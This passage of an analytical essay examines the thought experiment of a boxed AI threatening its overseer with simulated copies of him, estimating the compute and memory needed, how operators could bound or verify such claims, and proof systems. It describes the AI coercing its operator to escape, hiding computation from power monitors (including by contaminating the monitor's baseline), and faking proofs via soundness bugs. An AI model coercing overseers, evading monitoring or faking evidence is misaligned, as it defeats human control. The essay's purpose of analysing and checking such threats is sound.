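| Five-compartment neurons with changing synapses | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 2,600 | Lasting memories, neuromodulators, non-neuronal cells |
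| Detailed electrophysiology | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 260,000 | Most of the cell's chemistry, including its proteins and genes |
| Molecular detail | 4 × 10²⁹ to 10⁴³ | Up to 10¹⁵ | Quantum effects |

These are the costs of running a finished model. Fitting the model to a person's data could also take a lot of computing, but Zanichelli and colleagues found too little evidence to estimate how much.

In an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation, most participants expected the necessary level of detail to lie somewhere between spiking neurons and a model that also tracks chemical concentrations in each part of the cell. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that the chemical model would require 10²⁵ FLOP/s. Few experts expect to need to simulate individual molecules. Molecular simulations currently cover a few microseconds at most, while an ion channel can take milliseconds or longer to open. Zanichelli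 and colleagues think molecular simulations will mainly be used to improve simpler models.

Physics gives another reason to doubt the highest figures. Erasing a bit of information uses a minimum amount of energy, so a brain that runs on 20 watts can perform at most about 10²² irreversible operations a second. Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument conclusive, but thinks it unlikely that a computer would have to exceed such a limit to do what a brain does.

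### Matching abilities and matching a person

Carlsmith's own estimate is much lower than most of the figures in the table. He finds it plausible that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s would be enough to match the human brain's performance on cognitive tasks, and thinks 10¹⁵ is more likely than not enough, given the right software. He sees less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 10²¹. Besides counting spikes, he considers estimates that start with a part of the brain whose job computers can already do. The roboticist Hans Moravec, for example, estimated that a computer doing a billion calculations a second could replace the retina, and scaled this up to 10¹⁴ for the whole brain.

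Carlsmith uses "task performance" to mean giving the right outputs for the inputs, and he explicitly leaves out consciousness and continuity with a particular person. He compares the problem to looking at a steel bridge and working out how many bricks would be enough to build another across the same river. The brick bridge has to carry the same traffic, but it doesn't need parts that correspond to the steel one's girders.

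A copy of Dave would have less freedom to take shortcuts. A calculator can multiply two four-digit numbers in a handful of operations, but a copy of Dave doing the multiplication in his head would have to lose track of a digit, feel unsure and start again, as Dave might. Software that took a shortcut to the answer would match his ability but not his mental state. The inventor Ray Kurzweil allowed for a similar difference. He estimated that reproducing what the brain does would take around 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ calculations a second, but his upper bound for simulating someone's personality was 10¹⁹, because he allowed a thousand calculations for each spike at a synapse.

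Dave's copy has to do less than Carlsmith's model, which must perform every task a human brain can. The copy only has to read a message and react to it. But it must do so with Dave's memories, and storing those takes computer memory however few operations the copy performs. An H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. If Carlsmith is right, one H100 is probably fast enough to run a mind as able as Dave's, but it doesn't have enough memory to hold an emulation of Dave.

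### Simulations on the scale of a brain

A simulation by Wenlian Lu and colleagues had 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain, and 47.8 trillion synapses. It ran on 14,012 graphics chips (GPUs). Zanichelli and colleagues report that it ran 65 to 118.8 times slower than real time at average firing rates of 7 to 30 spikes a second. At those speeds, simulating five minutes of Dave's life would take about five and a half to ten hours. An earlier simulation of the human cerebellum, with 68 billion neurons, ran 578 times slower than real time on Japan's K computer.

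A copy running slower than real time would not notice, because the clock on its office wall would slow down too. But the AI couldn't truthfully tell Dave that it had copied him five minutes ago and that the copies were now reading the same message as he was. It would have to say that it planned to run the copies later, or that it had predicted the conversation and run them beforehand.

*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes another simulation with 86 billion neurons, but with 100 trillion synapses, about twice as many as Lu's. It ran on 18,432 nodes of the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen at 24.44 petaFLOP/s, or 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. The main part of the run took a little under 50 minutes. The paper doesn't report how much of the brain's time this covered, so the slowdown is unknown. The simulation uses simple integrate-and-fire neurons and synapses that never change.

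Kuriyama and colleagues simulated a smaller brain in more detail. Their model of a mouse's whole cortex has 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, and ran on 145,728 nodes of the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku at an estimated 7.31 petaFLOP/s. That is about 800 million FLOP/s per neuron, compared with about 280,000 in CerebroSim, though the two may have run at different speeds relative to real time. Simulating 86 billion neurons at the Fugaku run's level of detail and speed would take about 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, close to the table's figure for detailed electrophysiology.

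Researchers from the Jülich research centre in Germany and several partners are working towards simulating a whole human cortex on JUPITER, another supercomputer. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, estimate that JUPITER could hold 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. The biggest network they ran had 230 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses, on 1,024 GPUs. They estimated the requirements of larger networks by having four GPUs each build its share of a network as if the rest existed, and measuring the memory used. Their more realistic model, which covers 32 visual areas of a macaque's cortex with 4 million neurons, ran about 15 times slower than real time.

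### Why memory runs out first

By the table's figures, about 340 H100s could do the arithmetic for a five-compartment emulation of Dave in real time, but holding its 2,600 terabytes in memory would take about 9,000 Blackwell Ultras. A threatener who bought enough chips to store Dave would therefore have far more processing power than the emulation needed.

This imbalance has grown for decades. El Capitan is about 42,400 times faster than the Earth Simulator, a leading supercomputer of 2004, but has only 540 times as much memory, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. The speed of moving data has also lagged. Over the past twenty years or so, every two years the peak arithmetic speed of hardware has grown roughly threefold, the rate at which chips can read their memory 1.6-fold, and the rate at which they can exchange data 1.4-fold.

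This problem is severe for brain simulations because they do little arithmetic on each piece of data. When a neuron fires, the program must find its thousands of synapses and update the neurons they lead to, which may be scattered across memory or on other machines. Each update takes only a few operations, so the processors spend most of their time waiting for data. The nodes that ran CerebroSim could in theory do about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, so the simulation used roughly 1% of their capacity.

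Messages between machines cause a similar problem. In CerebroSim they average 357 bytes, but the network works best with packets of several thousand, so Feng and colleagues bundle messages that are going the same way. They also take advantage of the time a spike takes to arrive in a real brain. If a spike isn't due for 50 steps, the program can send it early, while the processors are busy with other work. Together, these methods made the whole simulation 59% to 262% faster than a standard communication method did.

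Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, show how fast a simulation can run when data don't have to travel far. They used Graphcore chips, which give each processor core its own small, fast memory. Four of these chips simulated a square millimetre of cortex, with about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses, 22.7 times faster than real time. Doubling the number of chips to eight slowed the simulation to 15.6 times real time at best.

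But such memory holds very little. At 300 million synapses for every four chips, 100 trillion synapses would need about 1.3 million chips, and communication between them would probably eliminate much of the speed advantage. Electricity would be a smaller obstacle. Schöfmann and colleagues measured about 13 billionths of a joule for each spike delivered to a synapse. If every synapse in a human brain received one spike a second and each spike used that much energy, the simulation would draw 1.3 megawatts, about 65,000 times as much as a real brain. Five minutes of electricity would cost about $11 at ten cents per kilowatt-hour.

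### Regenerating synapses from a rule

CerebroSim fits into memory partly because it regenerates its synapses when they're needed instead of storing them. Brain scans determine roughly how many neurons each region has and how strongly the regions connect, but the program picks the individual connections and their strengths and delays at random. It uses a pseudo-random number generator, which always produces the same sequence from the same starting number, or seed, so it can recreate a neuron's synapses exactly each time the neuron fires.

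In a test covering 0.78% of the brain, a more compact index reduced memory use to 65% of the original, and regenerating the synapses instead of storing them reduced it to 21.8%. Carlsmith mentions that Eugene Izhikevich had already regenerated the brain's anatomy at every time step in an early large brain simulation, when he lacked the 10,000 terabytes he needed for synaptic strengths. Golosio and colleagues note that Lu's simulation also avoids storing individual synapses.

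This wouldn't work for a copy of Dave, whose synapses are the result of how he grew and what has happened to him. A 64-bit seed can generate at most 2⁶⁴ different brains. Dave's synapses hold 400 trillion bits by the earlier estimate, so almost certainly no seed would produce them. General rules about how human brains connect might still save some space. The program could store only how Dave's brain differs from those rules, but the differences would include whatever makes his memories different from anyone else's.

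Regeneration also works only if the synapses stay the same. If one of Dave's synapses grows stronger as he reads the threat, the program has to record the change, or the synapse will return to its old strength at the next spike. Feng and colleagues left such changes out because there isn't yet enough evidence to set them realistically across a whole brain.

LineShine, one of today's largest supercomputers, might have enough memory to hold a very simplified Dave, if anyone had the data. CerebroSim's whole-brain model needs at least 4,608 of the machine's 22,680 nodes. If storing the synapses tripled its memory use, as the test suggests, it would need nearly 14,000. The software would need work too. Golosio and colleagues say that current practice is to generate a network afresh for each run, and that efficient ways of loading a complete wiring map from a file would help.

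An AI that invented gatekeepers instead of copying Dave could in principle regenerate them from seeds, because their synapses wouldn't have to match any particular person's. But it would need a rule that reliably produced a working mind with a coherent past. CerebroSim's rule produces plausible firing patterns, which is a much lower standard.

### The room, the body and the conversation

The copy also needs a simulated office. Suppose a program draws the copy's view as 10 million points, 100 times a second, using 10,000 operations per point each time. That comes to 10¹³ FLOP/s, less than a thousandth of what the least demanding emulation in the table requires. Sound and touch would add to this, but the office would have to be thousands of times more elaborate to need as much computation as the brain. It is harder to know what to draw, since the AI has only a text terminal and may never have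 seen Dave's office.

People disagree about how much of a body the copy needs. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the view that a faithful emulation might need a model of the original body, because hormones and other body chemistry constantly shape how a person feels, and practised movements depend on the exact size and weight of the person's limbs. The opposing view is that an adequate body only has to send the brain reasonable signals and respond to its commands, since people can lose limbs or have a cochlea replaced and remain themselves.

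The second view seems more plausible for a few minutes at a desk. The program wouldn't have to model Dave's liver. But a threat of torture would probably make his heart race and his hands sweat, and a copy that felt none of this might wonder why, so the program would have to send those sensations to the copy's brain at the right moments. It would also need to move the copy's fingers convincingly, which fast physics engines from robotics may already be able to do.

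Simulating the conversation takes almost no computation as long as the copy types what Dave typed, because the AI can repeat its own messages. If the copy says something new, the AI has to write a new reply, which takes about as much computation as the language model in the table. Other people are harder to simulate. A behavioural model might be enough for a stranger who knocks at the door, but if the copy telephones Dave's wife, the program has to imitate someone he knows extremely well. Emulating her would double the computation for the whole simulation and require data about her too. Making the telephone not work would avoid the call and take much less computation.

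### Simulating only a few minutes

The AI can start the copy from Dave's state when the conversation begins, without simulating his life up to then. Five minutes of a five-compartment emulation takes about 10²⁰ operations, roughly four million times fewer than forty years would. With Lu's much simpler model, a five-minute replay would take between 76,000 and 139,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $76,000 to $139,000 at an assumed price of a dollar per GPU-hour. The AI could save more by starting the copy a few seconds before the threat appears on the screen.

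A short replay might also allow some simplifications. The program could perhaps leave out the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement, because Dave hardly moves while he reads. The cerebellum contains most of the brain's neurons, but leaving it out would save a smaller share of the computation, because neurons in the cerebellum and brainstem have an average of 100 incoming synapses each in Lu's model, compared with 1,000 elsewhere. The program could perhaps also leave out the slow changes that store memories for years, but the copy would still have to remember the start of the AI's message when it reached the end.

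Shortening the replay doesn't reduce the memory required. Dave might recall any part of his past, so the whole emulation has to be loaded before the replay starts. At the five-compartment level, that takes 2,600 terabytes, even if the copy exists for less than a minute.

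## How many copies a confined AI could run

In Alexander's retelling, the boxed AI says it made a million copies of Dave five minutes ago. Because the AI is confined, its operators should know what hardware it has, so they can calculate the maximum number of copies it could have run without relying on its claim.

### Two ceilings

Let H be the speed of the hardware in FLOP/s, t the time available in seconds, and u the share of the hardware that the AI doesn't need for its own thinking. Let F be the FLOP/s that one copy needs to run in real time, and s the number of seconds each copy lives. Then:

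runs completed ≤ (H × t × u) / (F × s)

Memory limits how many copies can exist at once. Let M be the total memory, D the data that all the copies share, and m the memory that each copy needs for itself. Then:

copies held at once ≤ (M − D) / m

A machine with room for only a few copies can still complete many runs if it deletes each batch before starting the next. But if the AI says a million copies are reading its message now, the machine must have room for all of them at once for the claim to be true.

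### A million copies for five minutes

Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is probably enough to match a human brain's abilities, though it may not be enough to reproduce a person. If each copy needs that much, running a million copies for five minutes (300 seconds) takes 10⁶ × 300 × 10¹⁵, or 3 × 10²³, operations.

The table shows how long this would take on each of three machines, including if each copy needed more computation. It assumes that the AI uses none of the hardware itself and that every processor works at full speed. The server has eight GPUs, each capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and the cluster has 100,000 of the same GPUs. LineShine, the supercomputer that ran CerebroSim, has 22,680 nodes, each with a speed of about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s according to Feng and colleagues.

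| FLOP/s per copy | Eight-GPU server (8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s) | LineShine (2.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s) | 100,000-GPU cluster (10²⁰ FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 1.2 years | 30 hours | 50 minutes |
| 10¹⁸ | 1,200 years | 3.5 years | 35 days |
| 10²² | 12 million years | 35,000 years | 950 years |

The table lists LineShine's speed for 64-bit arithmetic but the GPUs' speed for less precise arithmetic, so the real gap between them is smaller than it appears there.

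At CerebroSim's efficiency of roughly 1%, the cluster would need three and a half days instead of 50 minutes. If the AI also needed nine tenths of the cluster to think, the job would take five weeks.

Torturing a million copies for a thousand years each, at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per copy, would occupy the whole cluster for about 10,000 years. Torturing each copy for an hour would take ten hours.

If the copies began only five minutes ago, the cluster could have completed at most 100,000 five-minute runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, and the server eight. Even eight copies, far fewer than a million, would give Dave a credence of 8/9 that he was a copy. A selfish Dave should then give in if the punishment is more than an eighth as harmful as surrender. To defeat the threat by counting operations, the operators would have to show that the AI could have run almost no copies.

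### Fitting the copies into memory

On a small machine, memory can limit how many copies an AI could run. If each copy stores the strengths of 100 trillion synapses at 4 bytes per synapse, it needs 400 terabytes. An eight-GPU server with 80 gigabytes per GPU has 0.64 terabytes of GPU memory, less than 1/600 of what one copy needs.

At 400 terabytes per copy, the 100,000-GPU cluster, with 8,000 terabytes, could hold 20 copies, and LineShine, with about 13,000, could hold 32. These counts are too high, because a copy must also record which neurons each synapse connects. By the earlier estimates, a copy needs 1,300 terabytes with simple spiking neurons or 2,600 with five-compartment ones, so the cluster could hold only six copies or three, respectively.

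Copies of the same person can share data, however. *Replication Ethics* (2017) notes that one brain scan would be enough for any number of emulations of one person, whereas emulating many people would take a scan of each. Copies can also share computer memory. If the synapses stay fixed for the five minutes, the cluster can store them once and have 7,600 terabytes left. If each of the 86 billion neurons needs 20 bytes for its voltage and the signals reaching it, each copy adds only 1.7 terabytes, and the cluster can hold about 4,400 copies.

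But some synapses may change as a copy reads the message. Suppose 1% of them do, and the program uses 8 bytes to record each change, six to identify the synapse and two for its new strength. Each copy then needs another 8 terabytes, and the cluster can hold only about 780 copies.

A million copies would therefore have to take turns. Running 4,400 at a time in real time, the cluster would take 19 hours. At the 65-fold slowdown of Lu's simulation, it would take about seven weeks. If the copies shared nothing and ran 20 at a time, it would take nearly six months even in real time.

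The small server could keep the synapses on disk but would have to fetch them constantly. If every neuron fires once a second, a copy uses all 400 terabytes of synapse data in each simulated second. Drives that deliver 10 gigabytes a second would need 11 hours to supply that much data, so five minutes of Dave's life would take more than four months to simulate.

### What could break the ceilings

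F is the least certain number in these formulas because nobody has proved how much computation a copy needs. The AI may be a much better programmer than any human and know shortcuts that its operators don't. If it could run Dave at 10¹³ FLOP/s, the bottom of Carlsmith's range, the server would have enough arithmetic capacity to complete a million five-minute runs in just over four days.

The AI could also avoid repeating work, because copies that start in the same state and receive the same inputs go through the same steps until something makes them differ. It could run one Dave for four minutes and fifty seconds, then split him into a million copies for the last ten seconds. That would take about a thirtieth of the computation needed to run a million copies for all five minutes.

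Clever programming is less likely to overcome the memory limit. At the earlier estimate of four bits per synapse, Dave's synapses hold 50 terabytes of information, about 80 times the server's memory. The AI could store a copy in much less memory only if most of that information made no difference to the copy, or if the AI could work it out from the rest.

Both ceilings also assume that the operators know about all the hardware. An AI that has secretly gained access to other machines is no longer confined, and the hardware in the box doesn't limit what it can run elsewhere. The laws of physics don't provide a useful limit either. Bostrom cites Seth Lloyd's calculation that they would allow a one-kilogram computer to perform up to 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second.

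The AI could also run more copies if its server went unobserved for a long time. In fourteen months, the server would have had time for a million runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, if it had enough memory. But the copies must have the same conversation that Dave is having, so runs completed before he sat down would match only if the AI had predicted what he would type.

If the operators make several of these mistakes, the errors multiply. Suppose the AI needs only a hundredth of the operations they assumed, has ten times as much hardware and has had ten times as long. The maximum number of runs is then 10,000 times higher, so the server could have run 80,000 copies instead of eight.

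### What operators can check

Operators can replace some of these assumptions with measurements. Researchers are developing suitable methods for international agreements on AI, under which inspectors would need to check whether a data centre was secretly training a model. Operators could use these methods to check whether a boxed AI is hiding something.

Ordinary software logs are useful only if the AI cannot alter them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes measuring chip use with electricity meters on each server's power supply units, protected by tamper-evident packaging and video cameras. Inspectors could also re-run parts of the declared programs and count the operations with hardware counters. The boxed AI's operators could compare the computing its known work should have required with the amount the machine used.

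*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives an upper limit on hidden computation, whatever its purpose, from a record of power use. This could also limit the number of copies. As a rough example, suppose a chip performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 850 watts, the peak power used in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026). A million five-minute copies at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each would then use 71 megawatt-hours, which costs about $7,100 at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. If only one megawatt-hour was unaccounted for, the AI could have run at most about 14,000 such copies.

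A power meter's position affects how much it can reveal about the AI's work. A meter for a whole building measures the AI's power use together with that of everything else in the building. The power supplies and wiring between the chips and the meter also smooth out some of the fluctuations that might reveal what the chips are doing.

A meter closer to the chip can help identify the kind of work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to the power supply of a single GPU and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. Kimpson fitted a statistical model to the current when the chip was idle or running a language model, using no examples of forbidden work. The statistical model flagged any five-second window that looked different. In a test on 188 episodes of training that alternated with ordinary use, some only about five seconds long, it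 detected every episode, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

Kimpson didn't test brain simulations. But the monitor looks for departures from normal work, so the operators wouldn't need to know in advance what an emulation of Dave looked like.

Its weakness is that somebody has to record the normal work first. If the AI is already running copies during that recording, the monitor may learn to accept them. In Kimpson's test, the alarm threshold came from 340 windows of permitted work, and contaminating that recording with just 18 windows of training stopped the monitor from detecting one form of hidden training. Neither false alarms nor a test with undisguised training would have revealed the problem, because false alarms didn't increase and the monitor still flagged over 99% of the undisguised training.

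The AI might also simulate Dave within its own chain of reasoning. The chip would then just be running a language model, so the current would look normal. But simulating a brain this way would take vastly more operations than running a dedicated program, and they would all count towards the limit on total computation.

Memory traffic might be the most revealing measurement for a detailed emulation. A copy that reads 400 terabytes of synapse data per simulated second would need all the fast-memory bandwidth of 50 LineShine nodes to run in real time, at about 8 terabytes a second each. The whole machine has enough bandwidth for about 450 such copies, or more if one read of a synapse could serve several copies at once. If trustworthy counters showed hardly any such traffic, the operators could conclude that no emulation of this kind was running.

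### Whether identical runs count separately

Even if the AI did complete a million identical runs, it is disputed whether they would amount to a million experiences or only one.

In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) asks whether two brains in identical states have two experiences (Duplication) or only one (Unification). He defends Duplication, partly on ethical grounds. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain to the world. And if the universe is infinite, as he thinks quite likely, chance has produced every possible human brain state somewhere, so under Unification nobody could cause any new pain.

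Bostrom's other main argument concerns evidence. The radiation left over from the early universe has a measured temperature of about 2.7 kelvin. In an infinite universe, some observers will mistakenly measure it as 3.1 kelvin. Such mistakes are rare, so scientists can normally assume they haven't made one. But Unification counts each possible experience once, however many people have it, so the mistaken experiences would be as common as the accurate ones.

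In a mailing-list reply, Bruno dismisses the ethical argument as "wishful thinking" and suggests that ethics could survive because some histories are rarer than others. He is right that a view can be true and have unwelcome moral consequences. The argument from evidence is harder to dismiss, because a defender of Unification would need another explanation of how people in an infinite universe could learn anything from measurements, including those that suggest the universe is infinite.

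Bostrom found only one explicit defence of Unification, by Zuboff, who imagines two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table. Surgeons swap matching parts until each brain has moved to the other end. If you are one of the brains, no single swap seems to move you, but you end up at the other end. Zuboff concludes that you were at both ends all along. Bostrom replies that there were two streams of experience throughout, whichever brain we say has moved.

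Schneider and Olum (2013), in *Anomalous Observers in the Subjectively Identical Reference Class*, consider a computer that does every calculation twice for reliability, as Tandem computers did. If identical runs count separately, it seems a person simulated on this machine counts as two. The odds that you are simulated would then depend, oddly, on how an engineer chose to prevent errors.

But Schneider and Olum think that counting identical runs as one is worse. They imagine a thousand simulated gamblers in ten groups of 100 identical copies, with each group betting on a different horse in a ten-horse race. If identical runs count as one, there are ten gamblers, each with a 1 in 10 chance of winning. After the race, the program makes a different tiny change to each of the 100 winners, too small for them to notice. If identical runs still count as one, there are now 100 winners and nine losers,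 so a gambler who hasn't heard the result should think the chance of having won is 100/109.

Bostrom suggests a test for when redundant hardware adds an experience. He imagines a computer made of copper wires that runs a conscious mind, then imagines slicing every component lengthwise and putting insulation between the halves. He argues that there are two minds once the halves can no longer affect each other, but only one if the doubled components rejoin after every small step. By this test, a machine that combines its duplicate results after each operation runs one copy of Dave, while a machine that keeps two simulations separate runs two. If the insulation leaks at random, Bostrom thinks there could be a fractional quantity of experience, so N might not be a whole number.

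Schneider and Olum also consider a computer that only copies each state of a simulation from another machine's memory. They find no clear reason to exclude this computer, or even a magnetic tape of the states, from the observers one might be. They regard this as a serious problem for this way of reasoning. It would also be a problem for the operators' arithmetic, because the AI could calculate Dave's five minutes once and then write out the results a million times. Bostrom's test would exclude these recordings because they cannot respond independently to different inputs. Kanai and Ma's requirement that a simulation respond correctly when disturbed would also exclude them.

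Forecasters of digital minds have similar trouble deciding what to count. The expert survey *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) considered whether to tell participants how to distinguish one digital mind from another. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, points out that one model on one cluster might act as a virtual friend to a hundred people, and counts the friends that users interact with. Counting operations would avoid the question of identity, but someone would still have to interpret the total. Shiller doubts that computing power will be a hard limit on the number of digital minds, but by "digital minds" he means AI systems with traits such as goals and personalities, which could need much less computing power than emulations.

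Suppose Dave is unsure how to count copies, and gives a credence of one half to Duplication and one half to the view that a million identical runs make only one copy. The calculation treats the copies' shared experience as separate from his own, as it certainly will be once the torture starts. His credence in being a copy is then about 1 if Duplication is true and 1/2 if the other view is, or about 3/4 overall. If he is selfish, he should give in only if the punishment is more than a third as harmful as surrender. If he were certain of Duplication, a punishment about a millionth as harmful as surrender would be enough.

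The AI could remove the doubt about whether identical copies count as more than one by making them differ, for example by giving each one different random noise. But it could then no longer save computation by running them as one for most of the five minutes.

### Threats to make copies later

An AI without enough hardware to run the copies now could threaten to make them later, on whatever computers it controls after escaping. Operators can't estimate an upper limit on that computing power by inspecting the AI's current hardware.

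Bostrom's 2003 paper on the simulation argument cites a rough estimate of 10⁴² operations per second for a computer with the mass of a large planet. Bostrom assumes that simulating a brain takes 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. For 100 billion people living 50 years each, he estimates a total of 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations. Multiplying these figures gives about ten times as many, but this hardly affects his argument. The planetary computer could simulate the mental life of everyone who has ever lived in a tiny fraction of a second.

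At 10²² FLOP/s per copy, the same computer could run a million five-minute copies of Dave in three trillionths of a second, compared with 950 years for the cluster. It could simulate a thousand years of torture for every copy, at the same level of detail, in about a third of a millisecond. The AI might not need a planet-sized computer. Bostrom also mentions Eric Drexler's design for a computer the size of a sugar cube, not counting its cooling and power supply, that would perform 10²¹ instructions per second, about ten times the speed of the cluster.

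Even with unlimited hardware, the AI could copy Dave only if it had kept enough data about him as he is today and escaped without his help. If he refuses and the operators erase it, it will never make the copies. If Dave thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that somebody will eventually make them, the punishment must be about a thousand times as harmful as surrender to make a selfish Dave give in, however many copies the AI promises. A thousand years of torture might be that harmful.

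But the AI's opponents might also have planetary computers one day. As in Elga's brain race, people who kept the AI confined could later run a billion copies of Dave hearing the same threat, and reward those who refused. If Dave thinks his own side is more likely than the AI to get such a computer and use it this way, he may gain more by refusing than by giving in.

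## Proving that a computation was run

The hardware in the box limits how many copies the AI could have run, but it doesn't show that the AI ran any. If the AI did run copies, it could offer Dave a succinct proof, which is a short cryptographic certificate that a stated program, run on a stated input, gave a stated output. Dave could check the certificate on an ordinary computer without trusting the AI or repeating the computation.

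### A strong prover and a weak verifier

Computer scientists call the party that does the work the prover and the party that checks it the verifier. Suppose a prover multiplies two matrices A and B, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and reports the product C. Recomputing C in the ordinary way would take a billion multiplications. Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues (2026), in *Maverick*, describe a check called Freivalds' algorithm that takes only three million. The verifier picks a random row of 1,000 numbers, r, and tests whether (rA)B equals rC. If C is wrong anywhere, the two sides will almost certainly differ, because the prover had to settle on C before seeing r.

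Methods for checking much more general computations grew out of work in the 1980s on interactive proofs, in which a verifier asks a prover randomly chosen questions. Blum's *How to Prove a Theorem So No One Else Can Claim It* (1986) describes a kind that gives very strong evidence that a theorem is true and that the prover knows a proof, while revealing nothing else about the proof. But the early general methods required an impossible amount of work from the prover. In 2008, Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum presented interactive proofs they had designed for "muggles", meaning provers with realistic computing power (*Delegating Computation*, 2017). The verifier's time in these proofs is nearly proportional to the length of the input.

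That method suits computations with few consecutive steps, because the verifier's work also grows with the number of those steps. An emulation that updates every millisecond has 300,000 consecutive steps in five minutes. Newer systems can reduce this burden by having the prover commit to intermediate values from the computation.

### From a program to a certificate

To prove that a general program ran correctly, the prover first translates it into instructions for a simple processor. *vApps* (2025) describes this process for RISC-V, an open instruction set. The prover then runs the program and records every step in a table called the execution trace. As *Unaligned Incentives* (2025) explains, each column is a register and each row is one clock cycle, so longer runs take more computation to prove.

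Equations connect the entries in the table. In an example from *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026), wherever the program adds two numbers, the result must equal their sum modulo 2³². Designers can also write equations directly for a neural network. Xia, Xu and Wang explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) that some functions are inefficient to express this way. For those, the prover uses a lookup, which shows that every input-output pair it used appears in a fixed table.

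The equations use arithmetic modulo a prime p, which keeps only the remainder after division by p. Modulo 7, for example, 3 + 5 wraps around to 1, so a cheat could claim that 3 + 5 is 1 and still satisfy the equation. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a proof system for language models that uses a prime of about 2.1 billion and limits the size of every quantity so that no equation can wrap around in this way.

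The prover must now commit to the trace, which means fixing the data so that the prover can reveal parts of it later but can't change them. The prover can do this with a Merkle tree, made by splitting the data into blocks, computing a short fingerprint of each, and combining the fingerprints in pairs until only one is left. To reveal one block out of a million, the prover sends the block and about 20 fingerprints from the tree, and the verifier uses them to recompute the final fingerprint and check that it matches the original.

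The prover treats the data as values of polynomials, because one false row in a trillion could change the result, and checking a few random rows of the trace would probably miss it. Two different polynomials of degree at most D can agree at no more than D points, so changing a single entry changes the polynomial almost everywhere. If D is a trillion and the verifier picks a random point from 2¹²⁴ possibilities, a false polynomial has less than a one in 10²⁵ chance of passing. Sable uses about that many possibilities for most of its checks.

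The sumcheck protocol applies this idea to long sums. Suppose a prover has committed to the numbers 3, 1, 4 and 2 and claims that they add up to 10. If we label them g(0,0), g(0,1), g(1,0) and g(1,1), the formula g(x, y) = 3 + x − 2y gives all four, and it can also be evaluated at other points.

1. The prover adds g(x, 0) and g(x, 1) and sends the result, 4 + 2x. The verifier checks that its values at x = 0 and x = 1, which are 4 and 6, add up to 10.
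2. The verifier picks a random x, say 5, where the formula gives 14. The prover sends g(5, y), which is 8 − 2y. Its values at y = 0 and y = 1 are 8 and 6, which add up to 14 as they should.
3. The verifier picks a random y, say 7, where the formula gives −6. The prover uses the commitment to show that g(5, 7) really is −6.

A prover who claimed a total of 11 would have to send a false formula in the first step. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so the false formula would almost certainly be wrong at the verifier's random x. The prover would then need another false formula to hide the error, and the verifier would catch the error at the end by checking against the commitment. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a billion terms takes 30 rounds.

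To avoid a long exchange of messages, the prover can replace the verifier's random choices with fingerprints of everything sent so far. The record of the prover's answers is the certificate. When Sable proves a language model's work on 4,096 tokens, the trace has about 83 billion entries, or 330 gigabytes at four bytes each. The certificate is 141 megabytes, and one processor core can check it in 19 seconds.

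### What the certificate guarantees

A proof system should be complete, meaning an honest prover can always convince the verifier of a true statement, and sound, meaning a cheating prover has almost no chance of convincing the verifier of a false one. Solberg calculates a soundness error of 2⁻¹⁰³ for Sable, under standard assumptions about its fingerprint function. In a zero-knowledge system, the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true. Sable isn't zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a secret model's weights. An AI that wanted to keep its emulation methods secret would need a zero-knowledge system.

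These guarantees assume that the software works as designed. *Introducing zkvmBlast* (Chaliasos, Ochoa and Thakore, 2026) presents a tool that searches proving systems for soundness bugs, which let a prover convince a verifier of something false. The Ethereum Foundation (2025) warns that many systems also rely on unproven mathematical conjectures to reach their intended security. If the boxed AI found a flaw that nobody else knew about, it could convince a verifier that it had run copies that never existed.

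### Proving costs in 2025 and 2026

Blockchain developers have driven much of the recent progress in proving that general programs were run, because they want to prove that a block of transactions is valid without every computer rerunning it. According to the Ethereum Foundation, the time to prove an Ethereum block fell from 16 minutes to 16 seconds in 2025, and the cost fell 45-fold. The Block's *Succinct introduces zkVM ‘SP1 Hypercube,’ claims real-time Ethereum proving* reports an average of 10.3 seconds on 200 consumer GPUs. In 2026 the developer Axiom reported an average of 2.4 seconds on 16 GPUs.

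Proofs for neural networks also take much less computation than they used to. *VeriLLM* (2025) describes their overhead as several orders of magnitude. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, which lets a provider prove that a particular model produced a response. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) puts FlashProve's proving time at 71 to 93 times what the model needs to process the prompt. The table compares FlashProve with other systems.

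| Computation | Hardware | Proving time | Compared with running it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM: 13-billion-parameter model, 2,048 tokens | One A100 | 803 seconds | Not stated | Solberg |
| Sable: 32-billion-parameter model, 4,096 tokens | One RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 seconds | 50 times its own engine, about 90 times a faster one | Solberg |
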